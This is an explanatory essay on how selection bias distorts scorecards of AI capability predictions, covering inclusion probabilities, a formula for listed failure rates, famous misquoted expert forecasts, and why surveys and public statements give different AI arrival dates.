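# Choosing a Representative Sample of AI Capability Predictions to Score

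## What is a prediction scorecard, and when is its sample unbiased?

A prediction scorecard is a list of predictions, each marked against what happened, usually summed up in a success or failure rate. Bloggers, journalists and forecasters have compiled many of them about artificial intelligence, often to argue that a group of people should or should not be believed. The rate depends on both how accurate the predictions were and how the compiler picked them.

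Suppose that of 100 predictions about what AI would not be able to do, 30 turned out wrong, so the true failure rate is 30%. One compiler, who likes blunders, records 15 of the wrong predictions and 7 of the right ones, which gives a failure rate of 68%. Another, who admires the people who made the predictions, records 5 wrong ones and 35 right ones, which gives a failure rate of 12.5%. Both compilers quoted accurately and marked every entry correctly, but the first scorecard makes the sceptics look hopeless and the second makes them look nearly always right.

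### The vocabulary of sampling

The 100 statements in this example are negative predictions, meaning statements that AI cannot or will not do something. Many are undated, meaning they have no deadline. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport reports an undated one from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said that large language models, the technology underneath AI agents, would never be able to deliver what their makers promised.

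The population is all the predictions that the scorecard is meant to draw a conclusion about. The sampling frame is the list or body of sources from which the compiler draws predictions, and it seldom matches the population. A prediction's inclusion probability is the chance that it ends up in the sample. If the population is everything a commentator has predicted and the frame is that commentator's newsletter, a prediction made only on a podcast has an inclusion probability of zero. For the compiler who likes blunders, the inclusion probability was 15 in 30, or one half, for a failure and 7 in 70, or one tenth, for a success.

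Selection bias is the error that arises when a prediction's chance of entering the scorecard is correlated with its outcome. Unequal chances alone do not bias the failure rate. A compiler who reads only English will miss every prediction in Chinese, but if predictions fail equally often in both languages, the failure rate will still be right on average. Meng (2018) states the general condition in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*: without selection bias, the chance of recording a value does not depend on the value itself. On a scorecard the value is "failed" or "came true", so the sample gives an unbiased failure rate when failures and successes have, on average, the same chance of entry.

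Some lists break this condition by their admission rules. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) includes 44 predictions by 30 people and admits only predictions that missed a deadline. Successful predictions therefore have an inclusion probability of zero, as do undated predictions regardless of outcome. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) admits only predictions that proved false or are still open. Such a list can be a good catalogue of errors, but its admission rule fixes the failure rate among resolved predictions at 100%. Keenable also counts only two of the 44 as too pessimistic about AI, but this is weak evidence that pessimists err less, because a prediction that AI will "never" do something has no deadline to miss.

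### Whose predictions?

A sample can only be unbiased for a stated question. As Meng points out about data in general, a dataset can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. Three questions recur in scorecards of AI predictions, and each has its own population.

- How reliable is one commentator? The population is everything that person predicted.
- How reliable are sceptics as a group? The population is the predictions of everyone who counts as a sceptic, including those nobody has heard of.
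- How reliable are the predictions that the public actually hears? Here a prediction that reached ten million people matters more than one that reached fifty.

The answers can differ widely even when nobody has selected which predictions to count. Suppose 21 sceptics made the 100 predictions. One prolific sceptic made 40 and got 20 wrong, a failure rate of 50%. The other twenty made three each and got 10 of their 60 wrong. The group's predictions failed 30% of the time, but the average of the members' individual failure rates is only 18%. If the prolific sceptic has 90% of the audience, about 47% of what the public heard was wrong. All of these figures are correct, but quoting the 47% as a measure of how reliable sceptics are is a sampling error, even though no predictions were left out.

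Real scorecards differ in the same way. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, examines a single critic of the AI industry, and Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, retires tables of his own dated forecasts after scoring them annually for years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs what it calls the loudest public predictions. Of its 12 forecasts, five had settled by August 2026 and four of those had missed, all by expecting too much of AI too soon. Two months later, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by professional-grade forecasters, the general public, AI experts and company leaders, and concluded that most had expected too little. The two results are compatible because Todd found that company leaders were the main group to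 err on the optimistic side, and loud predictions come disproportionately from people like them.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, asks anyone who publishes a dated AI forecast to state its target, its population and the exact quantity it estimates. Costa does not discuss scorecards, but stating the same three items for scorecards would settle many disagreements about them.

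### The selection formula

Once the population is fixed, a short calculation shows what selection does to the rate. Let p be the share of predictions in the population that failed, and let failures be r times as likely as successes to get onto the list. If each success has a chance s of entry, each failure has a chance rs. Out of N predictions, the list will then contain about pN × rs failures and (1 − p)N × s successes. Divide the failures by the total, and N and s cancel:

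**listed failure rate = pr / (pr + 1 − p)**

When r is 1, the formula returns p, so the list is unbiased. For the list of blunders, p = 30% and r = 5, so the formula gives 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.7), or 68%. When people list their own successes, r falls below 1. For the admirer's list, p is still 30% but r = 1/3, so the formula gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%.

The formula is easier to remember as odds. Selection multiplies the true odds of failure by r. The true odds here are 30 to 70, so if failures are five times as likely to be selected, the odds in the sample are 150 to 70.

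We can rarely observe r, because doing so requires both the selected list and the full record behind it. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, publishes both. The full record (State of AI Report, 2026) contains 69 graded predictions: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. If anything short of a full hit counts as a failure, 36 of the 69 failed, or 52%. A separate page, State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, lists ten hits and one partial hit, for a failure rate of 9%. A hit therefore had a 10 in 33 chance of appearing on that page and a failure had a 1 in 36 chance, which makes r about 1/11. The page is not deceptive, because its title makes the selection clear and the full record appears near the top. But a reader who saw the eleven predictions elsewhere, without that record, could not tell whether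 the overall failure rate was 9% or 52%.

### Why a longer list does not help

Adding entries to a suspicious scorecard may not make it more accurate, because s, which governs the length of the list, has dropped out of the formula. If the compiler who likes blunders works twice as hard and finds all 30 failures and 14 successes, the list doubles to 44 entries and the failure rate is still 68%. Extra work helps only after that, when there are no failures left to find and every new entry is a success. At 100 entries the list is a census, a scoring of every eligible prediction, and the error is gone.

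Meng gives an exact identity for this. With N items in the population and n on the list,

**error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ**

where ρ is the correlation between being on the list and having failed, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes in the population, a measure of how mixed they are. For the list of 22, ρ is 0.44, the square root is 1.88 and σ is 0.46. Their product is about 0.38, the 38 points between 30% and 68%. List length enters only through the middle term, which compares the entries with everything left out. A thousand entries are a lot if the population holds 1,100 predictions and very few if it holds a million.

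Even a very small correlation between people's answers and whether they respond makes a survey of a large population much less accurate. Meng estimated that in a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million voters would be about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem by comparing surveys with known vaccination rates. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overstated first-dose COVID-19 vaccination among US adults by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from address lists, was off by about 4 points. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a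 Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that a poll for the 2024 US election had larger errors in states with larger samples.

A longer list also makes the wrong failure rate look more certain. By the usual formula, a list of 22 entries with a 68% failure rate has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. A list of 2,200, drawn with the same fivefold preference from a much larger population, has a margin of about 2 points around the same wrong rate.

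Biased data can still be useful. In their reply, *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, conceded that it overstated vaccination but argued that they had built it to follow trends and compare places, which it can do if the bias stays steady. By early May, its ranking of the states by vaccination agreed well with the official one. But Bradley and colleagues had already pointed out that the bias grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the trend as well.

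The selection formula shows that a scorecard ranks two groups correctly if its compiler favours failures equally in both. Suppose 30% of sceptics' predictions and 50% of enthusiasts' predictions failed. If the compiler is five times as likely to list a failure as a success in both groups, the listed failure rates are 68% and 83%. Both are far too high, but their order is right, and so is the ratio between the two groups' odds of failure, because the same r multiplies both odds and cancels. If the compiler favours failures only among sceptics and samples enthusiasts fairly, the listed rates are 68% and 50%, so the group with the worse record appears to have the better one. Comparisons are distorted in this way whenever a compiler searches harder for one group's errors than for the other's.

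### Running the formula backwards

Usually r is unknown. The formula can still be turned round, to ask how strong the selection would have to be to explain a result away. Write L for the listed failure rate and choose a true rate p that would overturn the conclusion. Then

**r = [L / (1 − L)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]**

| Listed failure rate | r needed if the true rate is 50% | r needed if it is 30% | r needed if it is 10% |
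|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 9.3 | 36 |
| 95% | 19 | 44 | 171 |

If 60% of the predictions on a list failed, it may seem that "most of these predictions fail", but the true failure rate is only 50% if the compiler was one and a half times as likely to include a failure as a success. If 95% of the listed predictions failed, the compiler would have to have been 19 times as likely to include a failure for the true rate to be 50%. It is hard to imagine a compiler who was trying to be fair favoring failures that strongly, though one who was collecting mistakes easily could.

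To judge which values of r are plausible, we can look at a close parallel in medicine and psychology, publication bias, which is the tendency of journals and authors to publish results that worked. In *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta‐analyses*, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020) ask how many times higher a favourable result's chance of publication would have to be for this bias alone to explain a finding. For comparison, they estimated the actual ratio in 58 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The average was 1.17 overall, but it reached 4.70 in one collection on developmental psychology. The estimated 95th percentile was 3.51 overall and 9.94 in that collection.

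By that standard, the four misses in five at AI Forecast Ledger are fairly sturdy evidence that loud predictions usually fail, since r would have to be 4 to bring the 80% miss rate down to 50%. Five predictions are still too few to settle much. The standard also probably makes scorecards look more reliable than they are. Meta-analysts search for obscure and unreported results, and Mathur and VanderWeele found preliminary signs that this kept their ratios low. Few people who collect quotations search this way, and the State of AI Report's page of good calls shows an elevenfold preference, in this case for successes.

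Scorecards are also more fragile than meta-analyses in a way that no yardstick can fix. When Mathur and VanderWeele reanalysed a set of studies linking violent video games to aggression, excluding every favourable result only reduced the correlation from 0.15 to 0.08. Publication bias of the kind they modelled therefore could not have produced the whole effect, however severe it was. But excluding every failure from a scorecard reduces the failure rate to zero, so a large enough r can always account for the result.

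If someone has counted the population, its size limits the range of possible failure rates. The first list's 22 entries leave 78 of the 100 predictions unexamined. The failure rate is 15% if all 78 came true, in which case r was about 12, and 93% if all 78 failed. For the admirer's 40 entries, the same reasoning gives a range of 5% to 65%.

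## How do famous quotes and vivid failures mislead?

Three remarks about flight and nuclear energy often come up when people argue about how far to trust experts who call a technology impossible or distant. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but they flew in 1903. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed drawing power from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and within four years he was running the first reactor.

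The philosopher Toby Ord uses all three in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. He concludes that when eminent scientists deny that a technology is coming, we have reason to doubt the technology "but not to bet our lives against it". Yudkowsky (2017) had used the same remarks in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* to argue that a breakthrough often looks decades away even to the people about to make it, and that it would therefore be a mistake to wait for a clear sign that human-level AI is near.

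Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, largely agreed with both conclusions but thought that these cases supported them less strongly than Ord and Yudkowsky implied. His reply discusses how they found the cases and whether the cases are failures at all.

### Picked because they failed

Aird had four cases to consider from the entire history of technology predictions, counting Yudkowsky's broader use of nuclear engineering. A few randomly chosen cases can be very informative, so he did not think the small number was the main problem. But he guessed that Ord and Yudkowsky had either looked for failures that suited their argument or already knew of some from earlier searches of the same kind.

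Four failures found by looking for failures are almost no evidence of how often experts fail. Suppose experts have made 10,000 predictions about technology. If 99% of them were right, there are 100 failures to find, and if only 1% were right, there are 9,900. Someone looking for four will find them in either case. Four predictions drawn at random would be much more informative. If experts were right 1% of the time, the chance that all four were failures would be 0.99⁴, or 96%. If they were right 99% of the time, it would be 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million.

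Several readers objected in the comments on Aird's post. One compared the cases to weighing a single jelly baby, which teaches a lot to someone who has no idea how much a gram is. The comparison works only if you pick the jelly baby at random. Someone who searches the packet for the heaviest one learns that heavy ones exist but little about the rest. Still, one genuine case is enough to refute the belief that confident experts are never wrong, and Aird accepted that many people may start with something close to that belief.

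Yudkowsky's argument needs more than proof that such failures exist, though. He grants that some people correctly said flight was decades away, but argues that experts say "fifty years" with the same confidence whether the real answer is fifty years or two. Testing this requires collecting denials both from when flight was decades away and from when it was near. Someone who wrote every January from 1804 to 1903 that nobody would fly within the next ten years would have been right 90 times and wrong 10 times, but anyone collecting blunders would quote only the last ten.

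### The lower bound

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made the best counter-argument in the comments. Even cherry-picked cases are useful evidence, he wrote, if they come from a small enough set. If there have been only 100 important technologies, and two of them, nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, took almost the whole world by surprise, then at least 2% of important technologies did so, no matter how the two cases were chosen.

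If a search finds k surprises in a set of N members, the share of surprises is at least k/N, because checking the remaining members can only add to k. By the same reasoning, the compiler's list of 15 wrong predictions out of 100 showed that at least 15% of the 100 were wrong.

The floor depends on how many technologies the list includes. Kokotajlo thought both technologies might make even the top 20, which would raise the floor to 10%. A list of 1,000 would lower it to 0.2%. He admitted that he had no principled way of judging importance, and a person who draws up the list with aeroplanes and nuclear weapons already in mind can change the floor a lot. Nobody in this exchange examined the other 98 technologies, so the true share could be anything from 2% to 100%.

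The 2% is a share of technologies, whereas a scorecard measures a share of predictions. If experts confidently denied ten technologies and two of them arrived soon afterwards, 20% of the denials failed. If they denied 1,000 and the same two arrived, 0.2% failed. Kokotajlo's floor is 2% in both cases because it leaves out every technology that experts denied and that never arrived.

Aird replied that the bound applies to the most important technologies, while Ord and Yudkowsky sometimes wrote as if they meant technology forecasts in general. This hardly matters for Ord's purpose, because a 2% chance that something as consequential as nuclear weapons will catch the world unprepared is worth taking precautions against. For a scorecard, the bound is usually too weak to be useful because the population of predictions is so large. If commentators have made 10,000 predictions about AI, a list of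 44 failures proves only that at least 0.44% of them failed.

### Are the famous cases failures?

When someone asked Fermi what he meant by a remote possibility, he said ten percent, according to one of Ord's own footnotes. The physicist Isidor Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky reports the same estimate as 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. But events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Aird points out that we would need a larger and unbiased set of Fermi's predictions to find out whether his judgement was poor.

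A commenter replied that an expert who says "remote" and means 10% misleads the public about as badly as one who is wrong. That is a fair reason to count "remote possibility" as misleading when scoring what the public hears, but scoring Fermi's judgement requires using the 10%. Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying a year later that net power from fission, if possible at all, was fifty years off. That would be a much clearer failure, but Yudkowsky says he did not keep the citation.

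Rutherford's remark is harder to score because it is unclear how broadly he meant it. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reproduces the report in *The Times*. Rutherford was discussing experiments that bombarded atoms with protons from a new accelerator, and he said that "we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". He was right about those experiments. Szilard's idea relied instead on neutrons, which have no electric charge and so can reach the nucleus without being repelled. But *The Times* also reports that Rutherford dismissed anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms, and *Nature* summarised his warning just as broadly.

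The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy but played the idea down because he feared a terrible new weapon. Rutherford's pessimism also annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong, so the prediction helped cause its own failure. Aird thought this made the error less surprising, but a commenter thought it made technology look even harder to predict, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to lead to the discovery.

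The evidence for Wilbur Wright's remark is mostly his own memory. The fifty-year figure comes from a speech he gave to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908, seven years after the remark. He may have remembered it accurately, but Aird suggests that he may also have embellished it, or have been venting frustration in 1901 without making a serious forecast. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account by Wilbur, in which he predicted that people would fly some day but not "within our lifetime". Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, and *Time* has printed that version as Wilbur's own words.

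All three versions were wrong, so any of them would count as a failure on a scorecard. But the longest timeline is twenty times the shortest, so the choice of version matters when measuring how far off experts are. Wright made the remark privately to his brother, so it does not belong on a scorecard of public predictions.

Longer lists of such quotations may be no more reliable. Yudkowsky linked to an unsourced collection of quotations from famous people declaring flight impossible. Aird looked up the first and last of these. He found support for the first, but for the last he found only pages that used it for inspiration, also without citing a source.

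### Checking the famous AI quotations

Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and traced many of them to their original sources. He found real over-optimism among AI researchers from 1956 to 1973, but also that people commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known quotations.

In a 1970 *Life* magazine article, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent much time with Darrach for the article, said that the article contained many imaginary or out-of-context quotations. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about,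 called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot as nearly ready to explore the moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

None of this proves that the quotation is false. Minsky had a reason to disown it once it looked foolish, although he objected as soon as he saw it in print. He later said that at the time he had shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for this statement by Minsky is from 1981.

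Minsky's 1967 prediction shows that he was too optimistic, even without the *Life* quotation. He wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that prediction failed too. Scorers who use it instead of the *Life* quotation can still record a failure for Minsky without attributing to him a forecast of human-level AI by 1978.

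Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, did write the sentence that people quote, a 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". The surrounding passage is about which jobs machines would take over. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in tasks such as operating earth-moving equipment and in services that depend on face-to-face contact. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI.

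The context helps Simon less than this suggests. Comparative advantage is about relative productivity, so people can keep some jobs even when machines can do all of them. Simon also introduced the sentence with "technologically", which makes it look like a literal claim about what machines could do, and that claim failed. The context does rule out reading the sentence as a forecast that people would have no work left by 1980. Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years is easier to score.

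The errors about the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus came from people who described his work. He wrote the most substantial early critique of AI, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser had read conflicting accounts of it and suspected that the hostile ones were right. When he read the report itself, he judged its criticisms of 1960s AI methods largely correct and found that AI researchers who responded to it had often misrepresented it.

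Dreyfus's careless wording can affect how his negative predictions are scored. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", though other parts of his report show that he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time. Someone compiling predictions may mark such a sentence wrong if they read it by itself, because a modern digital computer can do the task, but may mark it right if they read the whole report.

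Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* sides with Seymour Papert, a collaborator of Minsky's, who wrote a rebuttal arguing that Dreyfus's report misdescribed chess programs and overlooked translation research going on nearby. Even if Papert was right about those programs, Dreyfus could still have been right about the limits of the methods behind them. Judging the report therefore requires checking each claim separately rather than reaching a general verdict on Dreyfus.

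### Trace the quotation before counting it

The compiler of a scorecard should therefore count a quotation only after tracing it to the original source. This means finding out who published it and when, and reading enough of the surrounding text to see what the speaker was predicting. If the only source is someone else's report, the compiler should also check whether the speaker disputed it.

Some entries in lists of failed forecasts are not predictions. *Overly optimistic AI claims*, an online list, includes Minsky in 1966 because he assigned an undergraduate the problem of computer vision as a summer project. The entry says he expected the student to solve the fundamental problems of object recognition in one summer, but it cites only the assignment as evidence, and a professor can set a hard problem without expecting a solution.

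Checking sources can introduce its own bias. One commenter on Aird's post doubted that the famous cases were more flawed than the average twentieth-century expert prediction, and complained that there were too many ways to justify not counting a prediction as serious. Suppose a scorecard has 40 failures and 40 successes, and half of each have unreliable sources. If the compiler checks every prediction and drops those with unreliable sources, 20 of each remain and the failure rate is still 50%. If the compiler checks only the failures, because those are the ones people complain about, 20 failures and 40 successes remain, and the rate drops to 33%. The compiler therefore has to apply the same source checks to successes and failures, preferably before knowing which are which.

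### A list with no denominator

Even a perfectly sourced list of failures lacks a denominator, the total number of predictions the failures came from. Keenable's catalogue of missed deadlines, for example, exists in several versions. One counts every statement separately and has 44 entries. Two others allow one entry per person and list 29 and 23 people, though all three have the same main title and cut-off date, 28 August 2026. Another version lists six misses by four people and apparently came from an automated search of 5,747 pages that took about eight minutes.

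The size of such a list depends on the search and the counting rule, so we can't use it to estimate how often predictions fail. Each person's share of the list depends on them too. Elon Musk accounts for six of the 44 entries when Keenable counts statements, but at most one of the 29 when it counts people.

All 29 forecasters in the 29-person version missed their deadlines for AI. Its headline, that in the last ten years "12 of 29 named forecasters" set deadlines that passed unmet, is easy to misread as a 41% failure rate. The 12 are the forecasters who made their predictions between 2016 and 2025. The number of forecasters who set deadlines and met them is not given anywhere.

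Comparing topics also requires knowing how many predictions were made about each one. Keenable notes that self-driving cars form the densest cluster of recent misses. People who make predictions about self-driving cars may be unusually unreliable, or there may be unusually many of them. If people made 100 dated predictions about cars and missed 10, and made 10 about jobs and missed 5, the list would show twice as many misses for cars, although the predictions about jobs failed five times as often. Keenable also observes that deadlines are getting shorter. Its rule for including predictions contributes to this pattern, because a prediction from 2025 can only have missed its deadline by August 2026 if the deadline was short.

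The entries show why sources matter even on a list this small. Keenable keeps Minsky's *Life* quotation while noting that he disputed it. Its only recent example of excessive pessimism is from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who predicted in 2018 that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. Keenable counts this as a miss because the language model GPT-3 came out in 2020 and the AI boom sped up. But Brooks's prediction was about what journalists would write, which can't be determined from the boom alone.

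Brooks marked the prediction as fulfilled in January 2021 because of an article in *The Economist* about the limitations of AI. That was generous, since the article did not quite announce the end of an era. In the same update, he admitted he had been too pessimistic in predicting that venture capitalists would not see through the hype around deep learning before 2021, because he now thought many of them already had. A list of missed deadlines would omit that error, since the event came earlier than he predicted. Both predictions come from a table of 14 that Brooks published on robotics and AI, and scoring the other rows would show far more about his reliability than scoring only the one Keenable chose.

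Keenable describes its list as a curated sample, not a census. Such a sample could still provide a lower bound like Kokotajlo's if someone counted all the predictions it might have included.

### Lists of people who were right

People also cherry-pick successful predictions. In a passage that Aird quotes, Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting are purely anecdotal, with supporters listing forecasts that look prescient and skeptics listing forecasts that failed badly. The State of AI Report, for example, has a page of its own good calls, although its compilers publish the misses elsewhere.

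*The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026) seems at first to offer another example. Matthews, a former journalist, attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 and concluded that the movement's interest in AI was a distraction from global poverty and animal welfare. He now thinks he was badly wrong. He remembers meeting, among others, Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who shapes the personality of Anthropic's model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. He adds that the forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, from the same circles, made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025.

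The essay also includes failures. Matthews describes his own at length. He cites the poor record of the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as a case of similar speculation going badly wrong, and notes that Cotra and Wildeford greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

Matthews's choice of people is biased. He writes that he does not remember everyone he met in 2015, and the three he names have all become prominent since. Someone who made the same bet on AI and had an undistinguished career would be harder to remember and less useful to his argument. Matthews is also lenient with errors on the optimists' side. He says that most of Leopold Aschenbrenner's predictions turned out right, and directly afterward gives him credit for projecting $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026. The actual figure was heading for $650–700 billion, at least 25% more than Aschenbrenner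 projected.

His examples support his main conclusion, that dismissing these people in 2015 was a mistake. They give weaker support to his decision to trust the whole community much more, because that depends on how often its members are right. A better test would be to list everyone on the 2015 conference programme who spoke about AI and look up what each of them had predicted.

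## Whose expectations never become public predictions?

Some of the people on that conference programme probably had firm expectations about AI but never published them. A compiler can't score unpublished expectations, so part of the selection happens before the search for predictions begins. This matters for a scorecard meant to show how well a whole group, such as AI researchers or sceptics, foresaw what would happen.

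*Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by the research project AI Impacts, gives five reasons why predictions of early dates for human-level AI are more likely than predictions of late ones to end up in a collection. Three are about what people choose to say, one is about what collectors write down, and one is about who becomes an expert.

### Why people with later dates say less

People tend to say things they think others don't already believe. As an example, AI Impacts points out that a Google search finds more pages saying that homeopathy works than pages denying it, which is probably a poor guide to public opinion. Authors want to surprise their readers, so someone who expects what everybody else expects has little reason to publish a prediction. This favours unusually early and unusually late dates for AI, such as five years or five hundred years away.

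Near events also worry people more than distant ones. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to warn people than someone who expects it in a century, and publishers probably prefer the more alarming book.

People who expect AI later may also make no prediction when they are discussing an earlier year. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it. The other five describe a world without it and make no prediction that a collector would notice. The median of all ten dates is about 2050, but the median of the five published ones is about 2025. A collector can't find the other five dates by searching harder, because those people never wrote them down.

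### Reverse predictions

Sometimes people do say that AI will take longer, but collectors leave their statements out. A reverse prediction is a statement that AI will not have arrived by a certain date. Someone gathering arrival dates can easily overlook it because it doesn't contain one.

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a machine has to convince human judges in a text conversation that it is a person. A dataset compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) included the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor. But in the published terms, *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the formal prediction is that no computer will have passed, Kapor is the "predictor" and Kurzweil is the "challenger".

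The omission also affects any scorecard of sceptics' predictions, because a collection without Kapor's statement is missing a negative prediction that will have failed if Kurzweil wins and succeeded if Kapor does. In late 2025, forecasters answering Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) on the prediction site Metaculus gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance.

The MIRI dataset also contained several forecasts of exactly 70 years. They came from a group that had apparently been asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The collectors recorded the "within 70 years" answers as predictions and ignored the others. If 30 out of 100 people had given that answer, the dataset would have shown 30 forecasts of 70 years and left out everyone else. A question about 40 years would have produced a cluster at 40 instead. Recording answers this way can also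 make optimists look cautious, since someone who expects AI in 15 years would answer "within 70 years".

AI Impacts later tried to remove this bias from its own version of the dataset. It looked in each statement for the earliest year by which the speaker implied that AI was more likely than not to exist, and the latest year by which the speaker implied that it was less likely than not to exist. A statement like Kurzweil's supplies the first date, and one like Kapor's supplies the second.

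Recent scorecards still contain few predictions that something would not happen. All 34 entries in the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions are about something AI would achieve or change. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) lists Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 but not Kapor's opposing prediction. It includes a few negative predictions, but its rules are lenient towards people who wrongly said that something would not happen. The September 2026 edition of AI Forecast Ledger has 11 forecasts, nearly all of them predicting that something would happen. One comes from a bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano over whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Ledger credits Yudkowsky with a hit but lists Christiano only as his opponent, without recording a miss for him.

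Bets are useful to a collector because they usually name both sides. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), three people staked $60,000 that US real GDP per capita would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033, and two staked $240,000 that it would not. At these 4-to-1 odds, the first side comes out ahead on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%, and the second only if it is below 20%. The first side may well think such growth unlikely, so a collector who recorded only the prediction that it will happen would leave out the more confident of the two predictions.

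### Optimists join the field

People who expect AI to progress quickly are probably more likely to become AI researchers. Within the field, the most optimistic researchers may be more likely to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. If so, experts would expect AI sooner than equally well-informed people chosen at random.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* looks for this effect in the MIRI dataset. Among people who made public statements from 2000 onwards, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI by 2033 and the median AI researcher outside AGI expected it by 2051, a gap AI Impacts describes as roughly two decades. The comparison includes only 13 AGI researchers and 16 others, and AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers had simply made their predictions earlier.

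Differences between groups bias a collection of predictions when some groups publish more than others. In this part of the dataset, 29 of the 41 statements came from AI or AGI researchers, so the combined median mostly reflects their views. The same problem affects surveys, since 80% of the ones AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at the same two groups.

People who work on AGI may also expect it sooner because they know more about it. AI Impacts acknowledges that this is hard to rule out and treats the two-decade gap as roughly the most that selection could account for. Later progress can't show whether selection or expertise explains the gap, because a group that attracts optimists may still turn out to be right. It would help to know what researchers expected before they entered the field.

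A newer survey found little sign of the effect. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes a panel of experts it has surveyed regularly since June 2025. It compared computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists in 408 pairings and found statistically significant differences in 32 (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. If joining the AI industry selected strongly for optimism, the industry group should have stood out. However, only 20 of its 76 members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the test is weak evidence about the people most committed to building AGI.

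### Do surveys give later dates?

If people who expect later dates tend to stay silent, surveys should produce later dates than volunteered statements do. Survey respondents answer because someone asked them. They don't need a striking opinion or a cause to promote, as someone writing a book might. Their answers are usually anonymous, and they often agree to take part before seeing the questions.

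AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares seven surveys with statements by roughly similar people. When a survey covered a mixed group, AI Impacts used a range for the statements.

| People surveyed | Median date in statements | Median date in survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI researchers (another survey) | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
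| Neither AI researchers nor futurists | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |
| AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | in range |
| Futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | in range |
| AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | in range |

AI Impacts concludes that publication bias probably makes the median public prediction less than a decade too early, and calls this a very rough estimate. The four differences that can be calculated average a little under ten years.

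The matching was also rough. AI Impacts sorted people into groups after only a brief look at who they were. The first two surveys in the table are interviews by the writer Alexander Kruel, which AI Impacts also counted among the statements, so it was partly comparing people with themselves. This overlap would make any real difference look smaller. The way AI Impacts dated the statements would have the same effect, because someone who says AI will exist by 2060 may expect it much sooner.

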